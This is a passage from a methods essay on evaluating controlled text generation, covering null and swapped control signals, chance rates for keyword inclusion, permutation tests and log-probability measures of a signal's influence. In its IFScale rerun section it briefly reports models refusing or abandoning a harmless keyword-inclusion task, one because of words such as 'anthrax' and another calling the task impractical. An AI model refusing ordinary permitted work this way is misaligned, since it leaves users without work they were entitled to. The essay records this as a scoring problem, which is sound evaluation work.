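| Topic, average of seven | 11.1 | 15.8 | 46.9 | 51.7 |
| Sentiment, average of two | 19.3 | 41.5 | 39.6 | 73.7 |
| Positive sentiment | 3.7 | 28.1 | 41.5 | 74.8 |
| Negative sentiment | 34.8 | 54.8 | 37.8 | 72.6 |
| Clickbait style | 36.3 | 48.9 | 33.3 | 60.7 |

(The running text of the paper exchanges the topic figures for B and BR, but its table and caption agree with the numbers here.)

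Comparing B with BC, or BR with BCR, isolates the effect of the gradient, which adds about 36 points for topics in both cases. Comparing B with BR, or BC with BCR, isolates the effect of reranking, which adds about 5 points in both cases. So for topics, the gradient accounts for most of the gain, and the two effects add together.

For sentiment, the gradient and reranking reinforce each other. The gradient adds 20 points without reranking and 32 with it. Reranking can only choose among passages the model has already written, and the gradient gives it more positive ones to choose from. If 3.7 per cent of unsteered passages are positive, a perfect ranker choosing one passage in ten would find a positive one about 31 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 28.1 per cent. In the topic experiment, the program kept three passages in ten instead of one, and this weaker selection may partly explain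 why reranking did so little there.

The separate rows also show failures that the averages hide. For negative sentiment, the gradient alone raised the rate from 34.8 to 37.8 per cent, a difference of four judgements out of 135 (fifteen openings, three samples each and three pairings per version). For clickbait, the gradient alone scored slightly below the base model. A paper that reported only B and BCR would have shown gains of 38 and 24 points in these two cases, and readers would probably have credited them to steering.

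Reranking also uses the attribute model, so the BR run still uses the control signal. Setting PPLM's step size to zero but leaving reranking on removes only the gradient.

### Swapped signals

A swapped signal keeps the format, approximate length and computation of the original and changes only the content. Let x(c) be the output for control signal c, and let h(x, c) measure how well a text x meets c, for example by counting keywords. For test item i and a signal taken from item j, the effect of the content is the average of

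h( x(cᵢ), cᵢ ) − h( x(cⱼ), cᵢ )

with the same opening and seed in both runs. Both outputs come from a system with a valid signal, so a change that any signal would cause cancels out. The experimenter should also score x(cⱼ) against cⱼ. If the output loses the old keywords and gains the new ones, it follows the signal. If it keeps the old ones, they probably come from the opening text. If it has neither, the swap has only disturbed the generator.

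The swapped signal has to differ from the original. With seven equally common topics, a random swap assigns the same topic again one time in seven, which makes the measured effect too small.

An experiment that requests every topic equally often for the same openings already includes swaps. Lorandi and Belz generated one text for each control value of every test item, so each output has a counterpart with another signal. In CoCon's topic test, Chan and colleagues requested four topics equally often, and a classifier chose among them. A generator that ignored the request would average 25 per cent, whatever its style. GPT-2 scored 22.5 per cent and CoCon 90.4 per cent, so CoCon's output clearly depends on the content of the signal. The same reasoning supports PPLM's average of 46.9 per cent over seven topics, since favouring one topic regardless of the request would mostly raise the score for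 that topic alone.

*ShapeLex* (2026) reports a swap test on a system that generates time series from written reports. With the correct reports, the correlation between requested and generated values was 0.363 for the end of the series and 0.563 for its mean. Shuffling the reports among the series reduced these to 0.085 and 0.020. The shuffled reports were as long and well written as the originals, so the drop must come from their content.

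DiffusEmp's results include something close to a swap. The system normally takes its signals from the reply in a similar training conversation, but in a reference run Bi and colleagues took them from the true reply. Intent accuracy was almost the same, at 84.2 and 83.7 per cent, so the model followed both sets of signals about equally well. But the similarity between the generated and true replies, measured by BERTScore, rose from 0.52 to 0.75. The model and the types of signal were the same, so the content of the signals must explain the rise.

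Swapping the whole signal can miss a model that ignores parts of it. Panaccione and colleagues tested five models that generate scans from reports, using 687 edits that each changed a single finding. The two models with the most credible scans depended on the report as a whole but barely responded when an edit added fluid around the lungs. The equivalent test for a list of five keywords is to replace one and check whether only that word changes in the output.

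Swaps can also create unusual combinations. When Panaccione and colleagues added fluid to a report, the median number of training scans with the same set of findings fell from 10.5 to 1. A model may similarly fail to follow a military bag after a recipe opening because that combination is rare in training, even though it would follow the same bag after a more ordinary opening. A test should therefore include some swaps between items with similar openings.

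### Opposite signals

Opposite signals usually give the largest contrast, so testing with them takes the fewest samples. Dathathri and colleagues print triplets of unsteered, positive and negative text with the same seed. After "The chicken", the positive version praises a moist and perfectly cooked dish, while the negative version turns the opening into "chickenpox" and warns of a bad flu season. If an implementation had swapped the two labels, this test would show it immediately.

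Comparing opposite signals doesn't show which one is responsible for the difference. In PPLM's sentiment results, the gradient alone raised positive text by 38 points and negative text by 3. Someone who compared only positive with negative steering could find a large difference and wrongly conclude that both directions work. Adding the null signal as a third condition reveals the imbalance. The comparison also can't be used for every signal, since a topic such as "military" has no obvious opposite.

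### Random signals of matched size

Random signals show how much of an effect comes from the mere presence of more input. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) studied prompts with worked examples, which are five to eight times longer than prompts without them. To separate length from content, Ovcharov replaced the examples with random text of the same length and measured how far each moved the model's internal state. In Llama 3.3 70B, the real examples moved it by 0.319 and random text by 0.252, so text without meaningful content produced 79 per cent of the shift. In Granite 8B, the figures were 0.610 and 0.087, or 14 per cent. A comparison with an empty prompt would have suggested that both models responded strongly to the examples.

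These figures measure internal states in a news classification task, so they don't show how much random text would change a generated passage. Ovcharov notes that random text differs from real examples in word frequencies and sentence structure as well as meaning, and suggests shuffled examples or wrong labels as finer controls.

Panaccione and colleagues used two such replacements, a report with its words scrambled and a text unrelated to medicine. They divide the resulting change in the scan by the typical distance between scans of two different cases. A value of 0 means that changing the report has no effect on the scan, and 1 means that the scan changes as much as if it belonged to another case. They point out that a large value shows only that the scan changes when the text does, not that it matches what the text says.

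A bag of words has no order, so scrambling it should have no effect. A better control is a random bag with the same number of words and similar word frequencies. Frequency matters in PPLM because common words dominate its gradient. For a steering vector, the control is a random vector of the same length, but this test is easy to pass. Swapping in a vector built for another purpose is a stricter test. In the Qwen experiment described earlier, only these swapped vectors revealed the lack of specificity.

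### Raising the strength from zero

If a method has a strength setting, the experimenter can raise it in steps and measure the requested property and the text quality at each one. The first step should be exactly zero, using the same seed as a run of the base model. For PPLM without reranking, the two texts should be identical. If they differ, the zero setting still changes something.

The setting that turns off the conditioning is sometimes far from where a user would expect it. Chan and colleagues show CoCon samples with the content word "Computers" and the opening "Foundational to this is". At a content bias of −100, the text is about independence and democracy. At −10, it is still about computers built by IBM, even though that bias divides the content's attention weight by about 22,000 relative to the rest. The content may have had nearly all of the block's attention weight to begin with,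 or the sample may be a coincidence. At 0 and 2, the text is clearly about computers, and at 10 it breaks down into repetitions of "specialised" and "computer-part".

An effect that grows steadily with control strength is hard to attribute to a lucky sample, but showing such a trend takes more than one text per setting. In one table of Dathathri and colleagues, PPLM with a step size of 0.03 produced a readable passage about potato research. In another table, the same opening, bag of words and step size produced a passage that kept repeating the word "science", which would score high on a keyword count. The useful range of strengths ends where text quality falls. Stopping the gradient updates after twenty tokens extended that range by preventing most of the repetition.

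If the topic score stays flat as control strength increases, this suggests that the signal isn't reaching the model or that another setting, such as PPLM's fusion weight, is cancelling it. A rising score could still come from a general disturbance that grows with strength. Repeating the sweep with a swapped signal, while still scoring for the original topic, shows whether the rise depends on the signal's content.

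### An audit of published ablations

Research on prediction from tables has a similar problem. A model may receive the meaning of the columns, such as their names and units, and researchers test the value of this knowledge by shuffling or deleting it. Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, distinguish two quantities, where Q stands for prediction performance:

content sensitivity = Q(intended) − Q(altered)

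predictive utility = Q(intended) − Q(reference)

The altered condition supplies wrong knowledge and the reference supplies none, so a large content sensitivity can mean that the right knowledge helps or that the wrong knowledge harms. In one test, Sheem and colleagues transferred a model between American and Korean health surveys and gave it known relations between variables. Reversing the relations produced a content sensitivity of 0.183, but the predictive utility was −0.002, with a wide margin of error. Randomising the directions instead gave a sensitivity of −0.001. Almost all of the 0.183 came from the harm done by the reversed relations.

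A suitable reference removes the component under test, preserves all other information and its format, and leaves the model and training procedure unchanged. Sheem and colleagues applied these three requirements to 25 published comparisons from nine studies. For 18 of the comparisons, the studies explicitly claimed that the knowledge improved prediction. Only one of these 18 had a control that isolated the claimed effect, 11 failed at least one requirement, and six were described too incompletely to judge. In one failed case, the prompt without column names also lacked the task description. In several others, the researchers had replaced the component that encodes text, which changed much more than the meaning of the names.

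These judgements are partly subjective. Two coders, one of them an author, at first agreed on whether the control preserved the other information in only 15 of the 25 comparisons. After they switched to a fixed checklist, their independent verdicts matched for 15 of the 18 claims. Sheem and colleagues stress that the sample is not an estimate of how common the problem is, and that a failed control doesn't make the original claim false.

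The three requirements apply directly to null signals in text generation. PPLM with a step size of zero and no reranking meets them. Comparing CoCon with plain GPT-2 doesn't, because this removes the trained block along with the content. In the audit, the choice of reference mattered even when all candidates qualified. Across 24 ways of replacing column names with generic labels, the estimated benefit changed sign depending on the labels on four of nine datasets. A text experiment should therefore use more than one null signal where possible, such as an empty list and a list of neutral words.

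The counts don't apply to controlled text generation, which none of the 25 comparisons involved. Altered signals also mean something different there. Changing the column names in a prediction task doesn't change the right answer, so wrong names can only mislead the model, whereas in text generation the signal defines the right answer. If a generator switches to negative text when the request changes to "negative", it is following the signal, and its lower score for positive text is a sign of control. Content sensitivity is therefore much closer to what a user of controlled generation wants, provided that the experimenter scores each output against the signal it received.

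Predictive utility corresponds to whether the method delivers more of the requested property than the base model would. It is smaller when the model can infer the same information without the signal. In a controlled test by Sheem and colleagues, the benefit of supplying a relation between variables rose from 0.002 to 0.242 when they removed the inputs from which the model could have computed that relation. An opening text can also supply such information. After "The general ordered", a military bag adds little, even if the generator follows every change of bag.

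## Counting keywords against chance

When the control signal is a list of words, the simplest score is the number of them that appear in the output. This score requires no classifier or human reader, but it means little until it is compared with the score of a generator that wasn't given the list. Both scores depend heavily on how the experimenter counts matches.

### Ways of counting

Researchers mostly use three measures. "Any" is the share of outputs that contain at least one requested word. "All" is the share that contain every requested word. Keyword coverage is the share of requested words that appear, averaged over the outputs.

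A generator's score can vary widely with how keyword use is measured. If a generator includes each of four keywords 65 per cent of the time, independently of the others, its coverage is 65 per cent. At least one keyword appears in 98.5 per cent of its outputs (1 − 0.35⁴), but all four appear in only 17.9 per cent (0.65⁴).

The chance rate also depends on the measure. The table assumes that each keyword appears once in 1,000 tokens of ordinary text and that outputs are 100 tokens long. All figures are percentages.

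| Measure | Chance with exact matching | Chance if looser matching doubles the matches | Score of the generator above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 33 | 55 | 98.5 |
| Coverage | 9.5 | 18 | 65 |
| All | 0.008 | 0.1 | 17.9 |

Here, a score of 50 per cent on "any" would be weak evidence that the list had an effect, but 18 per cent on "all" would be overwhelming evidence.

"Any" also reaches its maximum quickly. BOLT and two rival methods that Liu and colleagues tested, COLD and MuCola, all scored 100 per cent on it, even though COLD's printed sample begins "The last time I server keyboard, server, and client".

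Exact matching accepts a keyword only as written. Stemming strips endings, so "protective" and "protection" count as the same word, and lemmatisation reduces each word to its dictionary form, so "ran" counts as "run". Pascual and colleagues chose stemming because a program that must use the exact form may write redundant phrases such as "protective protection". Looser matching normally raises both the score and the chance rate, but it can introduce errors. In Lorandi and Belz's tests, CBART scored 100 per cent with exact matching but 98.9 per cent with lemmatisation, probably because the lemmatiser made mistakes.

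The crudest method searches for the keyword as a string of letters, even inside other words. It would find "plea" in "please" and "server" in "observer", and Liu and colleagues had both keywords on their lists. Any of these rules can support a fair test if the experimenter also applies it to the outputs used to calculate the chance rate.

### How often a listed word appears by luck

Suppose each token in an output has a probability r of being a word from the list, whatever the tokens around it are. The probability that a given token is not on the list is 1 − r, and the probability that none of n tokens is on the list is (1 − r)ⁿ. Therefore

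P(at least one listed word) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For a bag of words, r is the sum of the words' rates. If 50 words each appear once in 10,000 tokens on average, r = 50/10,000 = 0.005. About 22 per cent of 50-token texts would then contain at least one of these words by chance (1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22), even though each word has only a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing.

The chance rate rises sharply with text length. With the same bag, it is 9.5 per cent for 20 tokens and 39 per cent for 100. A method that merely makes the text longer will therefore raise its "any" score. This matters when systems have different length limits, as in the experiments by Lorandi and Belz, who kept each system's default settings. The limit was 20 for CBART, 50 for BOLT, and 100 for the prompted models Falcon and LLaMa2.

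The formula is good enough for planning an experiment but can be badly wrong about the result, because words are not independent. A text that mentions a battlefield is likely to mention troops too. Suppose one text in ten is about war and has r = 0.05, while the other nine never use a word from the bag. The average rate is still 0.005, but only 9 per cent of 50-token texts now contain a listed word, because the matches are concentrated in a few texts. Clustering therefore lowers the chance rate for "any", but it raises the rate for "all".

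The opening text can raise the chance rate. After "The general ordered", the words in a military bag might have a combined frequency of 0.02, which gives a chance rate of 64 per cent. Sampling settings can lower it. If a program draws only from the ten most probable tokens, as PPLM does, it will rarely produce an uncommon word unless the context strongly suggests it, so word frequencies from a general corpus overstate the chance rate.

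Since these errors go in both directions, no standard correction will fix them. It is better to generate texts with the null signal, using the same openings, length limit and sampling settings, and score them with the same list and matching rule.

### Measured chance rates

Sasazawa, Morishita and colleagues (2023) report such a baseline in *Controlling keywords and their positions in text generation*. They trained BART to summarise news articles and a small GPT model to write short stories. The control signal was a phrase of one to three words taken from the human-written summary or story, and in some versions it also included the phrase's intended position in the text. The table gives the percentage of outputs that contained the phrase.

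| Dataset | No phrase given | Phrase given | Phrase and position given |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 27.5 | 71.3 | 80.8 |
| XSum summaries | 23.4 | 86.4 | 92.1 |
| ROCStories stories | 0.5 | 53.0 | 57.2 |

The formula would have predicted a chance rate near zero in all three cases, because a phrase such as "true miracle dog" is extremely rare in English. That was right for the story model, which had no article to draw on. A summariser's chance rate is higher because the article it reads often contains the phrase, and a good summary tends to pick out the same facts as the human one.

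Judged by the score alone, the phrase worked least well for stories. Subtracting the chance rate changes the order. The gain was 52.5 points for stories, 43.8 for CNN/DailyMail and 63.0 for XSum. Another reasonable correction divides the gain by the room for improvement:

(score − chance) / (100 − chance)

This gives 53 per cent for stories, 60 per cent for CNN/DailyMail and 82 per cent for XSum, so stories again rank last. The plain difference shows how many more texts will contain the phrase if the user supplies it. The ratio estimates how often the signal succeeds when the phrase would otherwise be missing. A paper should report the chance rate so that readers can calculate either figure.

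All three requested phrases appeared in 39.1 per cent of CNN/DailyMail summaries, 62.5 per cent of XSum summaries and 9.2 per cent of stories. If each phrase's appearance were independent of the others, the single-phrase scores would predict 36, 65 and 15 per cent. The summary results are close to these figures, but in the stories each additional phrase seems to have made the others harder to include. A score for one keyword therefore doesn't reliably predict performance on several.

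### Chance rates for position

Tests of phrase position need their own chance rate. Sasazawa and colleagues divided each text into ten equal parts and checked whether the phrase appeared in the requested one. A random guess would be right 10 per cent of the time, but the version that received only the phrase, without a position, put it in the right tenth in 18.7 per cent of all CNN/DailyMail summaries, or 26 per cent of those that contained the phrase. Generated and human summaries tend to present facts in a similar order, so the phrase often lands in the right position without a request.

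When the model also received the position, the figure rose to 47.0 per cent of all summaries, or 58 per cent of those with the phrase. This is still a clear effect compared with 26 per cent, but smaller than a comparison with 10 per cent would suggest.

The chance rate also varied along the text. Without a requested position, the phrase landed in the right place 52.6 per cent of the time if it belonged in the first tenth, but 8.7 per cent if it belonged between 60 and 70 per cent of the way through. A model that ignored the requested position would therefore still appear successful in a test that mostly requested early positions.

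Late positions also led to more omissions. When the model received the phrase, its position and the text length, it left out 4.7 per cent of phrases meant for the first tenth of the text and 32.4 per cent of those meant for the last. Sasazawa and colleagues suggest that the text already written makes it harder to fit the phrase in. Another possible cause is that a model that misses an early position can still use the phrase later, but after missing a position at the end it has no text left to write.

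### Scoring every output against every list

An experiment that tests several keyword lists already produces most of the data needed to measure how often keywords appear by chance. Researchers can score each output against every list, including those the generator did not receive. The results form a grid with one row for each list given and one column for each list scored. This hypothetical example shows the percentage of outputs that contain at least one word from each column's list.

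| List given | Military words | Religious words | Space words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 30 | 9 | 4 |
| Religious | 22 | 12 | 4 |
| Space | 23 | 9 | 7 |

The cells to compare are those in the same column, because they all use the same words. Military words appear in 30 per cent of the outputs that should have them and in 22.5 per cent of the others. For religious words the figures are 12 and 9 per cent, and for space words 7 and 4 per cent. The differences across the first row (30, 9 and 4 per cent) arise mostly because the words in the military list are more common, so comparing along that row would wrongly suggest a strong military effect.

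A permutation test shows whether the diagonal of the grid is higher than luck would explain:

1. For each opening, generate one output with each of the K lists.
2. Score every output against every list.
3. Calculate T, the average of the cells in which the list given and the list scored are the same, over all openings.
4. Within each opening, randomly reassign the outputs to the lists and calculate T again. Repeat this 9,999 times.
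5. Calculate p = (1 + the number of reassignments with T at least as high as the real one) / 10,000.

If the generator ignores the list, all outputs for a given opening come from the same distribution, and every assignment of outputs to lists is equally likely. The real T should then be typical of the values from the reassignments. If it exceeds nearly all of them, p is small, and we can reject the hypothesis that the generator ignores the list. The test doesn't require estimating word frequencies, and it remains valid when words cluster.

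The reassignment has to stay within each opening. Suppose each opening has only one list, chosen to suit it, such as food words for a recipe and military words for a battle. Even a generator that ignores the lists would then have a high diagonal, and shuffling across openings would give a small p. The experiment also needs enough possible assignments. One opening with four lists allows only 24, so p cannot fall below about 4 per cent, while seven lists allow 5,040.

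The off-diagonal cells differ slightly from a null-signal baseline. If a generator follows its lists well, its outputs for the space list will be about space, and military words may be rarer in them than in ordinary text. Suppose military words appear in 2 per cent of these outputs, in 10 per cent of outputs with no list and in 30 per cent of outputs with the military list. The content sensitivity is then 28 points, but the predictive utility, which compares outputs with the military list to outputs with no list, is only 20. Related lists cause the opposite problem, because an output about satellites may well contain "scientist", which raises the off-diagonal cells and makes a real effect look smaller.

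### Comparing two inclusion rates

Suppose 30 per cent of 200 texts generated with a bag of words contain a word from the bag, and so do 22 per cent of 200 texts generated with the null signal. The usual test divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p̄ (1 − p̄) (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p̄ is the overall rate, 0.26. The standard error is √(0.26 × 0.74 × 0.01), or 0.044, so z = 0.08/0.044, or about 1.8, which is below the usual 5 per cent threshold of 1.96. If the bag had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 7 per cent of the time.

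If the 22 per cent came from the formula, it could easily be wrong by more than the 8-point difference between it and the 30 per cent. An experimenter who treated it as exact would include only the uncertainty in the 30 per cent in the standard error. This would give a z of 2.7 and make the result look more secure than it is.

If the true rates are 30 and 22 per cent, an experiment needs about 470 texts in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of passing the threshold. When steered texts are slow to produce, extra null-signal texts can help. With 200 steered texts and 2,000 null-signal texts, the same rates would give z = 2.6.

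Using the same opening and seed in both conditions can also help, because the experimenter can then compare the texts in pairs. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the steered text contains a listed word, and c the number in which only the null-signal text does. The test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

In the example, 60 steered texts and 44 null-signal texts contain a listed word, so b − c = 16. If 36 pairs have a listed word in both texts, then b = 24 and c = 8, and z = 2.8. If paired texts match no more often than unrelated texts, z stays at about 1.8.

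All these calculations assume that the texts, or the pairs, are independent. Two hundred texts from ten openings contain less information than 200 texts from 200 openings, because one unusual opening can affect 20 texts. If an experimenter tests seven lists separately, there is about a 30 per cent chance that at least one will pass the 5 per cent threshold by luck.

### One attribute out of K

For some control signals, the chance rate follows from the design. Suppose an experiment requests K attributes equally often for each opening, and each output has exactly one of them according to the classifier. Let q₁, …, q_K be the probabilities with which a generator that ignores the request produces each attribute. These probabilities add up to 1. The generator succeeds with probability q_k when the request is for attribute k, so its average accuracy is

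(1/K) q₁ + … + (1/K) q_K = (1/K)(q₁ + … + q_K) = 1/K

A generator that ignores the requested topic gets the same average score whatever topics it prefers. With four topics, a generator that always writes about sport scores 100 per cent when asked for sport and zero for the other three, an average of 25 per cent. A generator that spreads its texts evenly over the topics also averages 25 per cent. A paper should therefore report the average over all the requested attributes, not just the best score.

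If the generator also uses the same seed for each request, its K outputs for an opening are identical. One of the K requests then matches, so the measured accuracy is exactly 1/K. With different seeds, the measured accuracy varies around an expected value of 1/K.

The 1/K rule fails when some attributes are requested more often than others. If 70 per cent of the requests are for positive text, a generator that always writes positively scores 70 per cent. The rule also fails if an output can have several of the attributes or none. In the human evaluation of PPLM, annotators could decide that a passage did not fit the topic, and unsteered GPT-2 averaged 11.1 per cent over seven topics, below the 14.3 per cent that 1/K would give. Keyword lists have the same problem, since a text can contain words from several lists or from none, so their chance rate has to come from a null signal or a grid.

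### Four systems on the same keyword lists

Lorandi and Belz ran CBART, BOLT, Falcon 40B and LLaMa2 70B on the seven four-word lists from the BOLT paper, such as "Bible, church, priest, saint". The two chat models received either a plain instruction or one with two worked examples. The figures are percentages.

| System | Any | All | Lemmatised coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBART | 100 | 100 | 98.9 |
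| BOLT | 99.0 | 26.7 | 64.7 |
| LLaMa2, instruction only | 89.8 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| LLaMa2, with examples | 62.5 | 17.7 | 39.6 |
| Falcon, instruction only | 63.6 | 28.8 | 46.1 |
| Falcon, with examples | 77.1 | 27.0 | 53.3 |

CBART keeps every keyword by design, so its perfect score shows only that the program works. BOLT's near-perfect score on "any" reproduces the original result, but only about a quarter of its texts contained all four words. On "all", BOLT and both chat models with a plain instruction scored within about two points of each other, so a user who needed the full list would have little reason to choose between them. A user who wanted at least a hint of the topic would prefer BOLT to Falcon, because BOLT almost always included some of the words, while Falcon included none in 36 per cent of its texts.

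The paper's summary score averages "any", "all" and two versions of lemmatised coverage. BOLT scores 64.1 and LLaMa2 with a plain instruction scores 58.9, but the average is hard to interpret because its components have very different chance rates.

The comparison is also uneven in places. BOLT took nearly five minutes per text, so Lorandi and Belz ran it on only 35 openings, while the other systems also continued thousands of web texts, stories and image captions. LLaMa2's low score with examples comes largely from the stories and captions, where it performed far worse.

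Lorandi and Belz did not run any model without keywords, so the chance rate for these lists is unknown, though probably low. If each keyword appears once in 10,000 tokens, the formula gives a chance rate for "any" of about 2 per cent in 50 tokens and 4 per cent in 100. Chance at that rate cannot explain even the lowest score in the table. But some lists contain more common words, such as "court" and "culture", and some openings suit one list much better than another. Without a baseline, readers cannot tell how much of the score for a particular list or type of opening comes from words the model would have used anyway.

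The missing baseline can be computed from the existing texts. Lorandi and Belz used all seven lists after every opening and published the outputs, so scoring each output against the other six lists would fill in the grid and allow the permutation test.

### Chat models and omitted words

More capable chat models include nearly every word on a short list. According to *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o followed a single instruction to include certain keywords 98 per cent of the time. It wrote the requested number of sentences 73 per cent of the time.

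GPT-4o also avoided forbidden keywords 95 per cent of the time, but this is much weaker evidence. The chance rate for avoiding a list of words is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is high when the words are rare. If the forbidden words would appear in only 5 per cent of ordinary answers, a model that ignored the instruction would also score 95 per cent.

Choudhury, Kumar and Martin (2025), in *GPT's Devastated and LLaMA's Content*, asked GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 for sentences that contained three keywords, such as "finals", "semester" and "math", and expressed a given emotion. With lemmatised matching, GPT-4 included all three words in 93.6 per cent of its sentences and at least two in every sentence. LLaMA-3 included all three in 78.1 per cent.

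When LLaMA-3 failed, it usually omitted either all three keywords or just one. None of the keywords appeared in 9.2 per cent of its sentences, two appeared in 11.6 per cent, and only one appeared in about 1 per cent. If the model had dropped words independently, its coverage of 86.2 per cent would have implied that 0.3 per cent of sentences had no keywords. The real figure was about thirty times as high, so the model probably ignored the whole list in those sentences. Sampling LLaMA-3 ten times reduced the share with no keywords to 1.9 per cent but did not reduce the share missing exactly one, which was 12.8 per cent.

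Longer lists make omissions the main problem. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark that asks for a business report that includes 10 to 500 listed words exactly as given. They took the words from American companies' annual filings and tested 20 models with five random seeds for each list length. If a model returned only a list of words, the program tried again, to prevent the easiest way of inflating the count.

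The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 98.4 per cent of the keywords when given 100 and 68.9 per cent when given 500. Some weaker models' scores fell much sooner and then seemed to level off at between 7 and 15 per cent. Jaroslawicz and colleagues call these levels accuracy floors. They do not report a run without keywords, and a business report will contain some business words anyway, so the floors could be partly or wholly due to chance.

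The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest another explanation.

| Words requested | Share included (per cent) | Number included |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.0 | 39 |
| 100 | 43.4 | 43 |
| 250 | 16.6 | 42 |
| 500 | 8.5 | 43 |

The model included about forty of the requested words, regardless of how many it was asked for. If the words had appeared only by chance, the share of requested words included would have stayed roughly constant and the number would have grown as the list got longer. The 8.5 per cent is therefore a rough upper limit on the chance rate for reports of this length, and the 78 per cent at 50 words is far above it.

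The positions of the missed words in the list give further evidence. A model that ignored the list would miss words near the beginning as often as words near the end, because the program chose the words at random. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate for the last third of the list by the error rate for the first third. For most models, this ratio was highest for lists of around 150 to 200 words and fell towards 1 for longer lists, which they interpret as a shift to uniform failure.

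That fall is partly arithmetic. When nearly every word is missing, both error rates are close to 100 per cent, so their ratio has to be close to 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ratio was 1.17 at 500 words. If the middle third had an average error rate, the model included about 16 per cent of the words in the first third and 1 per cent of those in the last, so it was still using the list, but mostly the beginning.

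Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), a report by a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, describes a rerun of IFScale in May 2026. Three of the original models scored within about 10 points of their earlier results at 500 words. Newer models reached 100 per cent at 500, so Arize extended the vocabulary to 10,000 words.

| Model | Result on longer lists | Typical failure |
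|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | About 99 per cent up to 5,000 words, with one dip | Stopped partway and explained that the task was impractical |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very high up to 5,000 words | Used up its output on reasoning and wrote little or no report |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half of 5,000 words | Refused lists with certain combinations of words |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Omissions from about 750 words, nearly half missing at 2,000 | Left words out |

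If a report contains 500 randomly chosen words in their exact form, the model certainly used its control signal. It is still unclear which items the model left out and whether the user will notice. At 99 per cent coverage of 5,000 words, about fifty are missing from a report too long to check by eye, and the "all" score would be zero despite the high coverage.

Coverage alone also misrepresents refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some lists because of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". A refusal contains almost none of the requested words, so a keyword count would give it the same score as a report that ignored the list, even though the refusal was a response to the list. Refusals, empty outputs and unfinished reports therefore each need a category separate from finished reports with missing words.

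Individual keywords can still appear by chance. Arize mentions "customer" and "revenue" as typical keywords, and most business reports would contain both even if the prompt didn't list them. An experimenter can generate several reports with no keywords, note which of the keywords appear anyway, and score the rest separately. If a model includes nearly all the common keywords but misses many of the rare ones, its overall coverage will overstate how well it follows the list.

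## Measuring the signal's influence from the model's probabilities

Counting keywords works only if the control signal specifies words that the output should contain, which a learned prefix or a request for a gloomy tone does not. But a language model can assign a probability to any text, so an experimenter needs no word list or attribute classifier to measure how much the signal changes that probability.

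### The log-ratio of one text

The experimenter runs a finished text x through the model twice, with the signal and without it, and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens each time. The difference is the log-ratio:

r(x) = log p(x | c, s) − log p(x | s)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A log-ratio of 2 means the signal makes the text e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Zero means the signal makes no difference to this text, and a negative value means it makes the text less probable. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so it can reveal an influence too weak to notice in any one word. For example, an average gain of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 4 nats over 400 tokens, which makes the text about 55 times as probable.

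The log-ratio can rise while the text becomes less probable. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, calculated it for a fixed set of prompts and responses. A further stage of training lowered the log-probability that one Llama model gave the responses by 24 nats on average. The average log-ratio still rose by about 2 nats, to 99.6, which means the responses became slightly more dependent on their prompts.

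The two probabilities should come from the same model. In *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021) used the average log-ratio to test whether translation models use the sentences before the one they are translating. They trained a single model with varying amounts of context so that differences in training and architecture wouldn't affect the comparison. Their pre-trained English–German model hardly used the earlier English sentences, although its architecture gave it access to them.

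*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) instead trains a second model without the input. This avoids giving a model an empty input it wasn't trained on, but the comparison again includes differences between two training runs.

### Mutual information between signal and output

To measure influence in general, the experimenter generates outputs with many signals and averages their log-ratios. Suppose that p(x | s) is itself an average over the signals, weighted by how often each occurs:

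p(x | s) = Σ_c p(c) · p(x | c, s)

The average log-ratio is then the mutual information between signal and output, which measures how much an output reveals about the signal that produced it. It is zero exactly when the model ignores its signal. With two equally common signals, it cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

A null-signal run gives a different distribution, q(x), which describes what the model writes when it receives no signal. A formula in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) shows what happens if q takes the place of the average:

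average log-ratio against q = mutual information + KL( p(x | s) ‖ q(x) )

The null run adds a KL divergence, which is never negative, so it can only increase the measured influence. This extra term measures how much the model's typical output with a signal differs from its output without one.

The two hypothetical generators from the first section show how much this matters. These are the percentages of their texts on each subject.

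| Subject | No bag | A, military bag | A, religion bag | B, either bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 5 | 5 | 40 | 30 |
| Religion | 5 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Other | 90 | 55 | 55 | 65 |

For simplicity, treat the subject as the whole output. If the bags are equally common, generator A's average distribution is 22.5 per cent war, 22.5 per cent religion and 55 per cent other. With the military bag, a religious text has a log-ratio of ln(0.40/0.225) = 0.575, a war text has ln(0.05/0.225) = −1.504, and any other text has zero. The average is

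0.40 × 0.575 − 0.05 × 1.504 = 0.155 nats

and the religion bag gives the same figure. Generator B writes the same mixture with either bag, so all its log-ratios are zero and so is its mutual information.

Measured against the no-bag run, A averages 0.561 nats and B averages 0.326. This baseline thus gives B a substantial score, even though no one could tell from B's output which bag it received.

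Generator A scores higher by either method even though it writes about the wrong subject, so mutual information measures how sensitive the text is to the signal, not whether the signal controls the subject as intended. The experimenter has to read the texts with the highest log-ratios to check which subject the signal favors. Under the military bag, these would be religious texts.

In a real experiment, the average over signals comes from the same kind of grid as the keyword scores. The experimenter generates an output xᵢ with each of K signals, scores every output under all K signals, and calculates

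(1/K) Σᵢ log [ p(xᵢ | cᵢ, s) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ p(xᵢ | cⱼ, s) ) ]

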